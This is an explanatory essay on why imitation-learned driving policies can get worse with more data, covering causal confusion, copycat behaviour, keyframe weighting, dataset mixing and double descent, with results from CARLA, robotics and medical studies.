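Nobody seems to have directly replicated the comparison between 10 and 100 hours. Prakash, Behl and colleagues came close to repeating the 10-hour half in *Exploring Data Aggregation in Policy Learning for Vision-based Urban Autonomous Driving*. They recorded 10 new hours in Town 1 and trained a network with the CILRS design on them. In dense traffic in Town 2, under the same two new kinds of weather, it completed 16 of 50 trips (32%), reasonably close to the original 25%. This supports the 10-hour result, but they did not train on 100 hours, so they did not test the decline.

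Tests by Prakash and colleagues do raise doubts about the NoCrash benchmark. They ran the policy in all ten kinds of weather that the training data lacked. In Town 2, its score in dense traffic ranged from 0 of 25 trips in two kinds of weather to 11 of 25 in another. NoCrash uses only two of the ten, and they found that the two it uses did not reflect the overall pattern.

This matters because nearly all of the 2019 decline occurred in Town 2 under those two kinds of weather. On empty roads in Town 2, the 10-hour policy completed 66% of trips in familiar weather and 91% in new weather, although one would expect new weather to make driving harder. Codevilla and colleagues note that earlier work had found the same reversal. Whatever made Town 2 easier for the 10-hour policy at a wet sunset may not have helped the 100-hour policy, and the gap might have been smaller or larger in other weather.

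Prakash and colleagues also object that NoCrash is unfair to cautious drivers. Its time limit is how long the shortest route takes at a steady 5 km/h, with no allowance for traffic or red lights. When they let a programmed expert ignore traffic lights, it crashed more, but its success rate rose because it timed out less often.

Caution probably doesn't explain the 2019 result, although it could make a policy look worse than it is. Timeouts rose most on empty roads, where no traffic held the car up, and the 100-hour policy ran more red lights there than the 10-hour policy did. The red-light count presumably leaves out lights that a stalled car never reached, so it isn't conclusive on its own.

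A small experiment from before the main study gave a milder result, with more data clearly helping in the training town but making almost no difference in a new town with new weather. Codevilla (2019), in *On Building End-to-End Driving Models Through Imitation Learning*, trained an eight-layer network on 0.2, 1, 5 and 25 hours of CARLA driving. The network completed 44%, 44%, 60% and 76% of its trips in the training town. In Town 2 with new weather, it completed 0%, 4%, 8% and 4%, where 4% appears to be a single trip.

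Other choices made far more difference in Town 2, so the amount of data was evidently not what limited these policies in a new town. In a separate comparison, Codevilla replaced squared error with absolute error in the imitation loss, and the success rate in Town 2 rose from 20% to 52%.

In *On the Choice of Data for Efficient Training and Validation*, Klingner, Müller and colleagues (2022) later tested the effect of data amount with more varied recordings. Their network uses both a camera and laser scans. They trained it on driving from seven CARLA towns and tested it in an eighth. Their three datasets, sampled twice a second, cover about 14, 23 and 32 hours of driving. The larger sets also contained more routes, with roughly the same mix of turns and straight driving.

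The main score, which combines how much of the route the car completes with penalties for collisions and traffic offences, rose from 16.8 to 28.8 and then 32.2 out of 100. Collisions with pedestrians and vehicles became less frequent, and the car ran about half as many red lights per kilometre. But the share of the route it completed fell from 91% to 79%, and the number of times it got stuck per kilometre rose from 2.4 to 11.8. That rate varied a lot between test runs.

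These policies changed as CILRS did in the new town and weather, crashing less and standing still more. Klingner and colleagues nevertheless recorded an improvement, because their score rewards a car for avoiding collisions even if it doesn't finish the route. NoCrash counts stalling and crashing equally as failures. The disagreement about whether more data helped therefore comes partly from how heavily each score penalizes getting stuck.

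They also found that the programmed expert itself got stuck 5.6 times per kilometre, and they think the policy learned some of this behaviour from the demonstrations. The demonstrations can't fully explain the problem, since the policy trained on the most data got stuck about twice as often as the expert. Still, *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets* (2024) reports that the expert's driving style significantly affects how well the learned policy drives. It also reports that researchers can shrink a CARLA dataset without losing important information by checking whether each frame changes what the policy has to predict. This fits the view that many recorded hours are redundant, but it doesn't show that redundant hours do harm, which is the more surprising part of the 2019 result.

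### More hours, or more of the same?

Neither the 2019 paper nor Codevilla's thesis explains how the 10 hours were picked from the 100. The released code may record it.

How the 10 hours were chosen affects what the comparison means. If they are a random sample, both datasets have the same mix of situations on average. For example, if the car stands still for a third of one dataset, it will stand still for about a third of the other. The extra data then did not make common cases a larger share of the total, so the hypothesis has to depend on repetition, with common behaviour appearing ten times as often while the number of distinct situations grows much less. If the 10 hours were instead the first ones recorded, or trips chosen for their variety, the mix may have differed too, and the experiment would then compare two kinds of data as well as two amounts.

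Codevilla and colleagues don't report how varied the data was at each dataset size, so their hypothesis rests on an inference that variety grew too slowly. Their best direct evidence is that the policy reacted better to common car models and colours than to unusual ones. This suggests that the variety of the data limited what the policy learned, but it doesn't show that the problem grew between 10 and 100 hours.

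The length of training may also have differed. Every 20,000 training steps, the researchers measured the policy's error on two hours of held-out driving, and stopped once the error had risen at three of these checks. Each step used 120 examples, or 2.4 million per 20,000 steps. If we count images from one camera at ten a second, that is nearly seven passes through the 10-hour dataset but only two-thirds of a pass through the 100-hour one. The two policies may therefore have stopped at quite different stages of learning.

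A policy's score can depend heavily on when training stops. In one training run by Klingner and colleagues, the score on the test routes swung between about 5 and 35 from one saved version of the policy to another, and showed no sign of settling by the end. If training for the 100-hour version of CILRS stopped at a low point, some of its decline would have little to do with the data. Averaging over four seeds reduces this risk, unless the stopping rule systematically suits one dataset size better.

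The decline may be real, and probably is on empty roads, but the experiment only added more of the same kind of driving. The extra hours came from the same 2.9 km of road, the same four kinds of weather and the same program, which responded to every pedestrian by the same rule. A fleet of cars that records for longer also tends to reach new streets and meet new drivers. The experiment is good evidence that hours alone are a poor measure of a driving dataset, but much weaker evidence that a larger and more varied dataset would make a policy worse.

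A cleaner experiment would vary the amount and variety of driving data separately. It could train policies on 10 and 100 hours from one town, and on 10 and 100 hours spread over ten towns, with a dozen seeds for each and the same number of training steps. Repetition would be the likely cause of the decline if it appeared only with one town. If it also appeared with ten, the amount of data itself might be the cause.

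## Why does a learned driver copy its own recent motion?

The cars that stood still until their time ran out in the 2019 experiment had learned that a stationary car nearly always stays stationary, which was true in their training data. Suppose a car waits 30 seconds at a red light while a logger records ten frames a second. The log will have about 300 frames of standing still, then one in which the driver sets off. A policy that just repeats the driver's previous action is right in 300 of the 301 frames, or 99.7%. It is right again in the next frame, because the previous action is now to accelerate.

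The one mistake barely increases the imitation loss. If the throttle is 0 during the wait and 0.6 at the start, the missed start adds 0.6/301, or about 0.002, to the average absolute error. A policy that watches the light but reacts half a second later than the recorded driver is wrong in five frames instead of one. Its average error is therefore five times as large as that of a policy that never sets off.

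After stopping at a red light, a policy that copies its previous action never sets off, because on the road the previous action is its own. In the log, the recorded driver accelerates when the light turns green, whatever the policy would have done, so the next frame gives the policy a new action to copy and it is wrong for only one frame. When the policy drives, it keeps copying its own decision to stay put, and the mistake lasts for the rest of the trip. Unlike a car that has drifted out of its lane, this one is exactly where the recorded driver was, but the log has no examples of a car still standing there five seconds after the light changed.

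CILRS, the policy in the 2019 experiment, received the car's speed but not the previous action. Speed is nearly as informative, since the car is still stationary in the frame where the driver first presses the accelerator. It acts as a shortcut, a cue that predicts the driver's action in the data without being the reason for it. Human reaction times make the problem slightly worse, because a driver who takes a second to respond to a green light produces ten frames of standing still at the green for every frame of pulling away.

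Drawing actions at random from the predicted probabilities doesn't solve the problem either. A policy that relies on speed alone has a 1 in 301 chance of setting off in each frame of the wait, so it sets off after about 30 seconds on average, whatever the colour of the light.

A policy that copied except when the light turned green would make no mistakes here, so its loss would be lower than that of a policy that always copied. But learning the exception means finding a few coloured pixels in a large image, and it lowers the average loss by only 0.002.

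### The brake light on the dashboard

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives a simpler example of a misleading cue. In it, one policy gets a camera image of the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. A second policy gets the same image with the dashboard covered. Both copy the recordings well, but only the second can drive, because the first has learned to brake when the light is on. In a three-second braking manoeuvre of 30 frames, the light is off in the first frame and on in the other 29, so this rule is wrong only in the frame where the driver decided to brake. When the first policy drives, no one else presses the brake, so the light stays off and the car doesn't brake.

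This is causal confusion, in which a policy treats something that merely accompanies the driver's action as its cause. Statisticians distinguish between observing a quantity and setting it. P(brake | light on) is how often the driver brakes in frames where the dashboard light is on, and it is close to 1. P(brake | do(light on)) is how often the driver would brake if someone switched the light on by hand, which is no higher than usual because people brake for pedestrians, not for dashboard lights. Logs provide the first probability, but a policy that drives needs the second because its own actions now determine whether the light is on. De Haan and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, getting the second probability right requires knowing which inputs cause the expert's actions.

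Extra inputs can therefore worsen the driving while lowering the error on held-out recordings. Those recordings come from the same driver, so the light predicts braking there too. Ordinary overfitting, by contrast, would raise the held-out error.

De Haan and colleagues take their driving evidence from Wang and colleagues, who trained policies in the video game Grand Theft Auto V with and without the car's past positions as input. The policy with this history predicted held-out driving better, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 0.834 against 0.989. But when it drove, it covered about half the distance (145 against 269) and needed more than twice as many interventions (2.94 against 1.30). It also had more collisions (6.49 against 3.38), though the spread was so large that the collision figures alone are weak evidence.

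Their own experiments isolate the effect better, using five small tasks: a toy problem in which a weak car has to rock its way up a hill, a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper, and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. For each task, they trained identical networks on the same demonstrations, with and without the expert's previous action in the input. In the Atari games, that action appeared as a small symbol on the screen. All the networks reached almost zero error on held-out demonstrations.

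Policies that did not see the previous action approached the expert's performance as the number of demonstrations grew, while policies that saw it needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or never did. In Pong, the policy shown the previous action as an extra symbol had a lower validation loss than the policy without it, but also a lower score. More data therefore fixed some confused policies but not others, even in tasks far simpler than driving.

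### Finding the real causes by trying them out

As a remedy, de Haan and colleagues propose letting the policy act and seeing which inputs it does better without. If the input consists of n separate factors, any of which may be a cause, there are 2ⁿ possible sets of causes. They train one network to work with any of these sets by hiding a random selection of factors in each training example and telling the network which ones it can use. Then they run the network with different sets and record the total reward for each run.

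For images, a second network first compresses each frame into 30 or 50 numbers. Thirty numbers allow about a billion selections, far too many to try. The method therefore assumes that each selected number adds or subtracts a fixed amount of reward, and estimates those amounts by linear regression. On the hill-climbing and Hopper tasks, the method closed most of the gap and identified the true causes within a few tens of attempts. GAIL, a different imitation method that also practises in the environment, needed about 1,500 attempts on Hopper. In Pong and UpNDown, the method performed as well as a policy that used the same compressed images without the printed symbol.

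The method depends on the factors being cleanly separated. When the researchers mixed the inputs of the hill-climbing task by a fixed rotation, the method's score fell from −137 to −145. The score of a variant that asks the expert what to do, instead of trying policies out, fell from −140 to −165, and this variant did not work at all in the Atari games. The researchers tested the method only in synthetic settings, and a camera image of a street does not separate cleanly into 30 factors. A developer also cannot let a car ignore pedestrians on a public road as a test, but could do so in a simulator.

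Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, present a method that requires less freedom to experiment. It only needs control over the system's starting state, with no rewards or further questions to the expert. They prove that, under certain assumptions, the method never hides an input that influences the expert. Their test problems are again small, a pole balanced on a cart and a simple robot arm.

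### When the previous action is hidden in the images

Leaving speed and the previous action out of a driving policy's inputs may not stop it from copying its own recent motion, as Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) point out in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*. The policy can still infer that motion from successive camera frames. If two frames are identical, for example, the car was standing still. The researchers call this copying the copycat problem, and expect it when the expert's actions change slowly and the observations reveal what the expert just did.

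Giving the driver a single frame avoids this copying but doesn't show how fast the car ahead is moving. Wen and colleagues found the same dilemma in six simulated control tasks, where they hid all velocities from the policy and left only joint positions. To measure copying, they trained a small network to predict each action from the previous nine. The network's squared error was between 3 and 38 times smaller for the learned policies than for the experts, so the policies repeated their past actions far more than the experts did. Some simulated cheetahs never started to move, like the car at the green light. Across the tasks, the policies that were most predictable relative to the expert tended to earn the least reward.

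One remedy splits the policy into two networks. The first turns the observations into features, and the second turns the features into an action. A third network, the adversary, is trained to predict the previous action from the features, while the first network is trained to make that prediction fail. Removing all information about the previous action would also remove information about the correct next action, because the two are usually the same. The adversary therefore also receives the correct next action, so that the first network learns to remove only the information about the previous action that the next action doesn't already provide. A further penalty discourages features that carry information the policy doesn't need.

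| Task | One observation | Two observations | Two, with the remedy | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1300 | 1750 | 2150 | 2348 |
| Hopper | 275 | 293 | 1086 | 1780 |
| Humanoid | 587 | 565 | 671 | 4963 |
| Reacher | −79 | −64 | −54 | −10 |
| Walker2d | 363 | 592 | 1296 | 2428 |
| HalfCheetah | −38 | 820 | 1250 | 1336 |

All rewards in the table except the expert's are averages over five training runs. A second observation helped in five of the six tasks, so the copycat problem does not always make history harmful. Even when history helps, the problem can hide how much more a policy could have gained from it. With the remedy, rewards rose in all six tasks, though in Humanoid the policy remained far below the expert.

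In Hopper, Wen and colleagues also checked what the adversary had changed inside the policy, leaving out the extra penalty. A network could recover the previous action from the policy's features with a squared error of 0.38 thousandths after ordinary training and 5.97 thousandths after training with the adversary, which is about the same as guessing from the next action alone. The adversary raised the policy's error in predicting the expert's next action from 0.89 to 9.48 thousandths, but it also raised the reward from 293 to 683. Anyone who chose the policy with the lower error on recorded behaviour would have picked the one with the lower reward. Wen and colleagues add that the gains did not yet carry over convincingly to policies that work from images, the kind a car needs.

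### More weight for the moment the light changes

A year later, Wen, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning*, tried something simpler that does work from images. They start from a condition for when training will favour copying. Call a frame a changepoint if the past actions don't predict the next one, and suppose that copying costs an error of 1 there and nothing elsewhere. The average error of the copying policy is then just the share of changepoints, ε. Training favours copying over the policy that drives best whenever

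average error of the best driver > ε

At the red light, ε is 1/301, or 0.33%. The best driver also makes errors on the recordings, since its network is imperfect and the demonstrations are noisy. If those errors average 1%, copying has the lower error. The condition is not a full theory, as Wen and colleagues acknowledge, because some third policy might drive well and have a lower error than copying. But it explains why a learned driver is more likely to learn to copy as waits get longer and images get harder to interpret.

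The remedy raises ε by giving changepoints more weight. A small network learns to predict the expert's actions from past actions alone. Wherever it makes a large error, something outside the car has probably changed, such as a light or the car in front. The driving policy then trains on the same log with extra weight on those frames. One version multiplies the loss by a fixed factor in the frames with the largest errors, and another increases the weight smoothly with the error. Finding these frames took less than 15 minutes even for the largest dataset.

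If the single frame in which the car sets off has weight W, the copying policy's weighted error is W/(300 + W). At W = 5 that is 1.6%, which is more than the best driver's 1% if the best driver's errors are evenly spread, though they may not be. The policy that reacts half a second late is wrong in that frame and the next four, so its weighted error is higher than the copying policy's at any W. Real drivers press the accelerator gradually, which spreads the change over several frames and should make this less of a problem.

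Wen and colleagues studied policies that receive a history of camera images, using the CARLA100 dataset and dense-traffic test from the 2019 study. Along a recorded drive, the errors of an ordinary policy with history closely matched those of the network that had no images, which suggests that the ordinary policy had mostly learned to copy. They report that keyframe weighting made imitation from image histories work in CARLA and beat every method they compared it with on the image-based robot tasks. But some frames are hard to predict only because the driver fidgeted, and the extra weight then goes to noise.

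### Making the policy look at the road first

Codevilla and colleagues kept the speed input in CILRS because a policy needs its current speed to determine whether to accelerate or brake to reach its target speed. They added the speed-prediction task to limit the input's side effects. A single image doesn't show how fast the car is going, so the network has to infer the speed from cues such as free space ahead, a bend or the state of a traffic light. A driver should also respond to these cues, so the hope is that once the image features contain them, the policy will depend less on the speed reading. The task did help, but the policy could still rely on the speed reading, and inertia failures still rose with more data.

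KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) describes an open driving policy with 68 million adjustable weights, trained in under a day on eight processors. It learned from about 1,800 hours of public recordings, about 1,650 of them from the Physical AI AV dataset. Cars mostly keep driving at roughly their current speed, so a policy can predict much of the future by assuming that nothing will change. According to KE:SAI, such a policy brakes too late when the car ahead slows down. The inertia problem therefore also affects moving cars, and braking late may be more dangerous than waiting unnecessarily at a green light.

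KE:SAI identifies target points as an equal concern. These points mark the intended route 40, 60 and 80 metres ahead. Steering towards them is easier than interpreting the camera image, and a policy that has learned to do so will follow a point even if it lies off the road. The habit has some use, since steering towards points on the route also brings a drifting car back.

Training has three stages. In the first, the network learns perception by locating other road users and mapping the scene from above. In the second, it gains a planner that receives the car's speed and learns to drive without target points. The third stage freezes the perception network and adds three target points, but each is left out of an example with a probability of 91%. All three are missing in 0.91³, or about 75%, of the examples, so the planner can't come to depend on them.

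The recipe also supplies the front-camera image from one second earlier, despite the experiments in which history made driving worse. KE:SAI argues that a single image contains no motion, so the planner's only clue to how the scene is changing is the car's own speed. The earlier image weakens that shortcut by showing whether the car ahead is getting closer. But it could also create another shortcut, because the policy may be able to tell whether it was braking by comparing the distance covered in the last second with the current speed.

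Based on its experiments, KE:SAI identifies four elements as central: the three stages, the initial omission of target points, the earlier image, and a diffusion planner that can commit to one branch of a fork instead of averaging the branches. With the same amount of computation, adding the target points late worked better than supplying them from the start. That comparison doesn't show how much introducing speed late helps. The planner has the speed reading as soon as it starts learning to drive, but the first stage has already made perception good by then, so responding to the scene is no longer so much harder than extrapolating. This lowers the left-hand side of Wen and colleagues' condition, while keyframe weighting raises the right-hand side.

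The finished policy drove better than two versions of NVIDIA's Alpamayo in AlpaSim, a driving simulator. The systems differ in many ways besides their protection against shortcuts, so the result supports the recipe as a whole more than any one part.

### Removing the shortcut or making it less attractive

An input can be removed if the policy doesn't need it and can't reconstruct it. Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026) come close to this in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*. They leave a large trained model unchanged and add a small network that learns corrections from a human who takes over when the robot errs. The correction is a_h − a_b, the human's action minus the model's. They prove that if the small network receives a_b as an input, learning the correction is equivalent to imitating the human's whole action from scratch. The network can cancel a_b by copying it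 with a minus sign, and must then learn all of a_h from a handful of corrections. More data doesn't remove this shortcut, because −a_b is part of the exact solution.

The proposed fix is to withhold a_b. With two hours of human data, the full method raised the success rate at plugging a connector into a socket from 10.0% to 53.3%. The removal still depends on the second network being small, because the large model computes a_b from the same images and a second network of similar size might learn to do the same.

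Speed is harder to do without, because a car's braking distance grows with the square of its speed and a policy has to know its speed to brake in time. The driving remedies therefore mostly keep the cue but reduce the benefit of relying on it. Keyframe weighting does this by changing the loss, while speed prediction and KE:SAI's first stage do it by making the alternative easier to learn. Training with target points randomly missing ensures that the policy can drive without them, but not that it ignores a bad point when one is present.

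Another option is to change the data until the cue is no longer reliable. In DAgger, introduced by Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, the learner drives and the expert provides the right action for the situations the learner gets into. Suppose the car sits at a green light for ten seconds and the expert labels all 100 frames "go". Staying put is now right in 300 of the 401 stationary frames, or 75%, instead of 99.7%. In Wen and colleagues' 2020 experiments, 1,000 expert labels collected this way raised the reward in Walker2d to 2170, close to the expert's 2428, without changing the policy's inputs.

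That success bears on a disagreement about what causes the problem. Guo and colleagues note that one earlier work attributed it to distribution shift caused by the policy's own actions rather than to causal confusion. On that view, the policy needs examples of being stuck more than it needs a way to identify what causes the expert's actions. The two explanations suggest different remedies, but they overlap a good deal, since the misleading cue does harm only once the policy's actions break the link between the cue and what the expert would do. Guo and colleagues consider the whole family of problems unsolved, with a separate fix for each case and none shown to work on another.

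Researchers can check whether a remedy has removed a shortcut by testing whether the policy still retains the information the shortcut relies on, as Wen and colleagues did for the previous action. That test can't settle the matter for speed, which a good policy should retain and use. A better test is to change only the speed reading. In a simulator, researchers could place a car at a light that is already green, with an empty road ahead, and give the policy a range of false speeds. A policy free of the shortcut would accelerate at every reading below the speed limit, perhaps more gently at some than at others. If the policy accelerates when the reading is 2 m/s but stays put when it is zero, it is still using the shortcut.

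Retraining can also test whether a remedy has stopped the policy from relying on the cue or has only made copying less attractive. Doubling the length of every red-light wait in the log halves ε but adds no new information about traffic lights. After retraining on this log, the car should stall more often if the remedy only made copying less attractive, and drive about as well as before if the policy no longer relies on the cue.

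## When can more data make a model worse?

If a fleet records ten times as many hours of the same kind of driving, rare cases keep the same share of the log. Policy A, which neglects them, still beats policy B by the same margin, but the log now holds ten times as many rare events to learn from. Imbalance alone therefore can't explain why a policy would drive worse after training on more data.

A decline must have some other cause. The new recordings may have a different mix of situations from the old ones. The training method may work poorly with certain amounts of data, even when the mix stays the same. Or the car may drive in conditions unlike those in the log, where fitting the log more closely doesn't help and may do harm.

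### When the new data have a different mix

Suppose a developer has 1,000 hours of driving from test drivers who sought out difficult streets, and rare cases make up 2% of it. The developer then adds 9,000 hours from ordinary commuters, in which rare cases make up 0.1%.

| Dataset | Rare hours | Rare share | Average loss of A | Average loss of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 hours | 20 | 2% | 0.138 | 0.128 |
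| 10,000 hours | 29 | 0.29% | 0.106 | 0.121 |

The larger dataset has 45% more rare driving, but the rare share of the data has fallen below 1.3%, the point at which A's average loss drops below B's. Training on the small dataset therefore selects B, and training on the large one selects A, whose error in rare cases is four times B's. The developer would probably not notice, because the selected policy's average loss has fallen from 0.128 to 0.106.

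The switch happens only if training cannot produce policy C, which does well in both kinds of situation. The developer could prevent the switch by counting each rare hour about seven times, which restores the 2% share and keeps the nine extra rare hours.

Some of the most direct evidence that adding data can make a model worse comes from medicine, where researchers often pool records from several hospitals. Shen, Raji and Chen (2024), in *The Data Addition Dilemma*, trained models to predict which intensive-care patients would die, using data from 12 American hospitals. Their main score, AUC, is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor.

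For one of the hospitals, a simple model trained on the hospital's own patients scored 0.842. Adding patients from the three most similar hospitals raised the score to 0.855, while adding patients from the three least similar lowered it to 0.826. Adding a mixture of patients from all the hospitals left it at 0.842. To measure similarity, the researchers trained a classifier to tell two hospitals' patients apart, and counted the hospitals as similar if the classifier did this poorly.

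Their explanation starts from a simple case. Let δ₁ be the distance between the original data and the test data, by some statistical measure, and δ₂ the distance between the added data and the test data. If distances combined linearly, a dataset of n examples, n₁ of them original, would be at distance

δ = (n₁/n) × δ₁ + (1 − n₁/n) × δ₂

Adding 9,000 examples at distance 0.5 to 1,000 at distance 0.1 raises the dataset's average distance from 0.1 to 0.46. Real measures of distance don't combine so neatly, but Shen and colleagues prove a similar result with a correction term. A larger dataset also reduces the error due to chance, so the model gets worse only if the greater distance adds more error than the larger dataset removes.

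It is hard to predict when more data will make a model worse. The similarity score had a correlation of only −0.30 with how well a model trained at one hospital performed at another, and differences in patients' age, sex and race did not significantly predict that performance. Adding data from one hospital raised the AUC by 0.08 at a second hospital and lowered it by 0.01 at a third. At another hospital, a neural network improved slightly even when the added data came from the three least similar hospitals.

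The average could also improve while results got worse for some patients. Adding data from the three most similar hospitals raised the AUC from 0.842 to 0.855, but accuracy in the patient group with the worst results fell from 75% to 50%. The groups were small, though, and at another hospital the same strategy raised the worst group's accuracy from 58% to 83%.

Extra data can make a model worse even when they come from a place where the model will be used. In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained networks to detect diseases in chest X-rays from four hospital datasets. They compared networks trained on images from one hospital with networks trained on images from two, and tested both kinds at both hospitals. They scored each network by its lowest accuracy across four groups: the patients with and without the disease at each hospital. Adding the second hospital's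 images lowered this score in 47 of 108 comparisons.

They think pooling the images creates a shortcut. Fluid around the lungs appears in 40% of the images in one dataset and 6% in another, so a network trained on both can use the hospital where an image was taken as a clue to the diagnosis, which it couldn't do with images from only one hospital. Networks pick up such clues easily. Many that were trained only to detect disease had learned features that perfectly separated hospitals, even hospitals missing from their training data.

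If a network bases its predictions on which hospital an image came from, accuracy should rise for patients whom this method classifies correctly and fall for the others. Both happened in 37 of the 47 cases where the worst group did worse. The extra images themselves helped somewhat, since adding a second hospital lowered the score in 51% of comparisons when Compton and colleagues kept the total number of images fixed, but in 43% when they let the total grow.

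The harm also depended on the disease. Pooling nearly always helped with enlarged hearts, which were easier for the networks to detect, and often hurt with pneumonia, which was harder. The researchers suggest that a network relies less on a shortcut when the real signs are easy to detect, which Wen and colleagues' condition for copying also implies. Equalising the disease rates often helped, but it did not reliably undo the harm from pooling.

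Combining driving logs from different fleets could create a similar shortcut. If one fleet drives in city centres and another on motorways, and their cameras are mounted at different heights, camera height would predict how often drivers brake.

Robotics researchers already face this problem. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025) studied Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million recorded robot tasks. It combines many smaller datasets, each with its own camera positions, backgrounds and tasks, and the datasets look little alike. When three policies trained on the collection were told to put a spoon on a towel in a simulator, all three consistently reached for a Coke can instead, as in a task from a different part of the collection.

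Xing and colleagues calculate how much information the viewpoint provides about the task when two datasets have no viewpoints or tasks in common. The score, from 0 (none) to 1 (all), is 4/(C + 4), where C is the total variety of viewpoints and tasks within the two datasets, measured in bits. If each dataset has one viewpoint and one task, C is 0 and the score is 1, so the viewpoint identifies the task completely. If each has four viewpoints and four tasks, with every combination equally common, C is 8 and the score is one third.

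Variety in the training data helps only if it doesn't introduce new correlations. In one simulated experiment, researchers raised the number of viewpoints from two to ten but gave each task its own viewpoint. The policy's success rate on new combinations of viewpoint and task fell to zero.

Xing and colleagues also trained a real robot arm on two tasks, each filmed from a different viewpoint. With the viewpoints swapped, the arm succeeded 20% of the time and often performed the wrong task. Success rose to 75% after they added demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both viewpoints, because the new data broke the link between viewpoint and task. They conclude that adding more data with the same fragmented structure can be harmful, but this is an inference, since their experiments changed what the datasets contained and did not test larger amounts of the same kind of data.

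### When the learning curve has a peak

Adding data can raise the error even if the mix of training data stays the same. A learning curve plots a model's error on new cases against the number of training examples. Even for ordinary linear regression, this curve can have a peak in the middle, though one would expect it to fall and then level off.

Nakkiran (2019), in *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression*, analyses a model with d features, where the true output is a weighted sum of the features plus random noise. Training estimates the weights from n examples by minimising squared error (least squares). With fewer examples than features, many sets of weights fit the examples perfectly, noise included. If the weights start at zero, gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting them in small steps, ends at the smallest of these sets, called the minimum-norm solution.

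A case with two features shows how adding an example can make a model worse. Suppose the first example has features (1, 0) and output y₁. The smallest weights that fit it are (y₁, 0). Now add a second example with features (1, 0.1) and output y₂. Only one pair of weights fits both examples, and its second weight is (y₂ − y₁)/0.1. If noise adds 0.5 to the difference between the outputs, that weight is wrong by 5. The error is this large because the examples' features differ by only 0.1, and the second weight has to turn that small difference into the whole difference in output.

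The same thing happens on a larger scale when n is close to d. Let S be the sum of the squared true weights and σ² the variance of the noise. The excess error is the expected squared error beyond the noise itself, which no model could predict. For independent features that follow a bell curve, it is

(1 − n/d) × S + σ² × n/(d − n − 1) when n is less than d − 1

σ² × d/(n − d − 1) when n is greater than d + 1

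Nakkiran gives approximations for large d, which leave out the −1 in the denominators. With 100 features, S = 1 and σ² = 1, the exact formulas give:

| Examples | Signal not yet learned | Error from fitting noise | Total excess error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.50 | 1.02 | 1.52 |
| 90 | 0.10 | 10.00 | 10.10 |
| 110 | 0 | 11.11 | 11.11 |
| 200 | 0 | 1.01 | 1.01 |

Increasing the number of examples from 50 to 90 makes the error more than six times as large. The model learns more of the signal, but it also has fewer ways to fit the noise, and the remaining ones require large weights. Past 100 examples, it can no longer fit every example, and the noise starts to average out. Even at 200 examples, the model is no better than one that always predicts zero, which has an excess error of 1.

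Researchers call this double descent, because the error can fall, rise to a peak and fall again. *Provable More Data Hurt in High Dimensional Least Squares Estimator* (2020) confirms the rise for linear models under certain assumptions by comparing confidence intervals for the error at different sample sizes. Nakkiran notes that deep networks can have a similar peak when they can only just fit their training data.

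A learning curve can also rise when a model has far fewer weights than examples. Loog, Viering and Mey (2019), in *Minimizers of the Empirical Risk and Risk Monotonicity*, call a method risk monotonic if one more training example never raises its average error over all the training sets it might receive. They prove that several standard methods are not risk monotonic, including linear regression with squared or absolute error. For any training set size, there are problems in which one more example raises the average error of these methods, even when error is measured by the same loss that training minimises.

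In one example, a model has a single weight w, which multiplies the input. Nearly every case has input 0.1 and output 1, but one in 100,000 has input 1 and output 1. Training without the rare case gives w = 10, which predicts the common case exactly. If the rare case appears once among ten training examples, w falls to about 1.7, and the model predicts 0.17 in common cases instead of 1. A training set of a hundred examples is more likely to contain the rare case than a set of one, so its expected error is about a quarter higher. In much larger sets, the common examples outweigh the rare one and the error falls again.

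Here a rare example worsens performance in common cases, which is the reverse of the usual worry about driving. This happens because the model is too simple. With a constant as a second weight, it could fit both cases exactly. But Loog and colleagues also computed a rising learning curve for a model with such a constant.

This is consistent with learning theory, whose standard results set an upper limit on a model's likely error. That limit falls as the training data grow, but the actual error can still rise as long as it stays below the limit.

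Regularisation removes the peak in some settings. It discourages large weights, for instance by adding λ times the sum of the squared weights to the loss. In *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues (2020) prove that with the best choice of λ, more data never raises the expected error in the kind of regression described above. The best λ for that regression is dσ²/S, which is 100 in the example. With this λ, the excess error falls steadily from about 0.78 at 50 examples to 0.65 at 90, 0.59 at 110 and 0.41 at 200. Tuned regularisation also reduced or removed the peak in their experiments with neural networks.

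The guarantee doesn't hold for all data. Nakkiran and colleagues give a counterexample in which the noise is larger for some inputs than for others. Loog and colleagues found a case where the error did not rise with more data until they added a small, untuned amount of regularisation.

Some learning methods never get worse in expectation with more data. One memorises its training examples and gives a default answer to everything else, so it is not much use for camera images, which never repeat exactly. A more practical safeguard is to keep the old policy unless the new one does better on held-out driving. This check can still give the wrong result by chance, and it offers little protection if the held-out driving comes from a different sort of place from where the car will be used.

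### When the car drives somewhere new

Suppose a policy can use two cues at junctions. The colour of the traffic light leads it to the right action 90% of the time in any town, because the network sometimes misreads the light. A pattern of shadows leads to the right action 99% of the time in the training town but only 50% of the time elsewhere. If the policy follows the shadows in a share s of its decisions, its accuracy is

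0.90 + 0.09s in the training town

0.90 − 0.40s in a new town

If retraining raises s from 0.2 to 0.8, accuracy rises from 91.8% to 97.2% in the training town but falls from 82% to 58% in the new town. A test on held-out driving from the training town would therefore rank the retrained policy higher. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a related trade-off for linear models, where relying on a misleading cue can reduce error as long as the test data resemble the training data.

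This explains how a better fit can produce a worse driver, but not why more data would raise s. Extra examples help a network find faint patterns, some of which will be shortcuts, but they also supply more exceptions to those shortcuts. The link between standing still and not accelerating is also so obvious that a network should not need a hundred hours of data to learn it.

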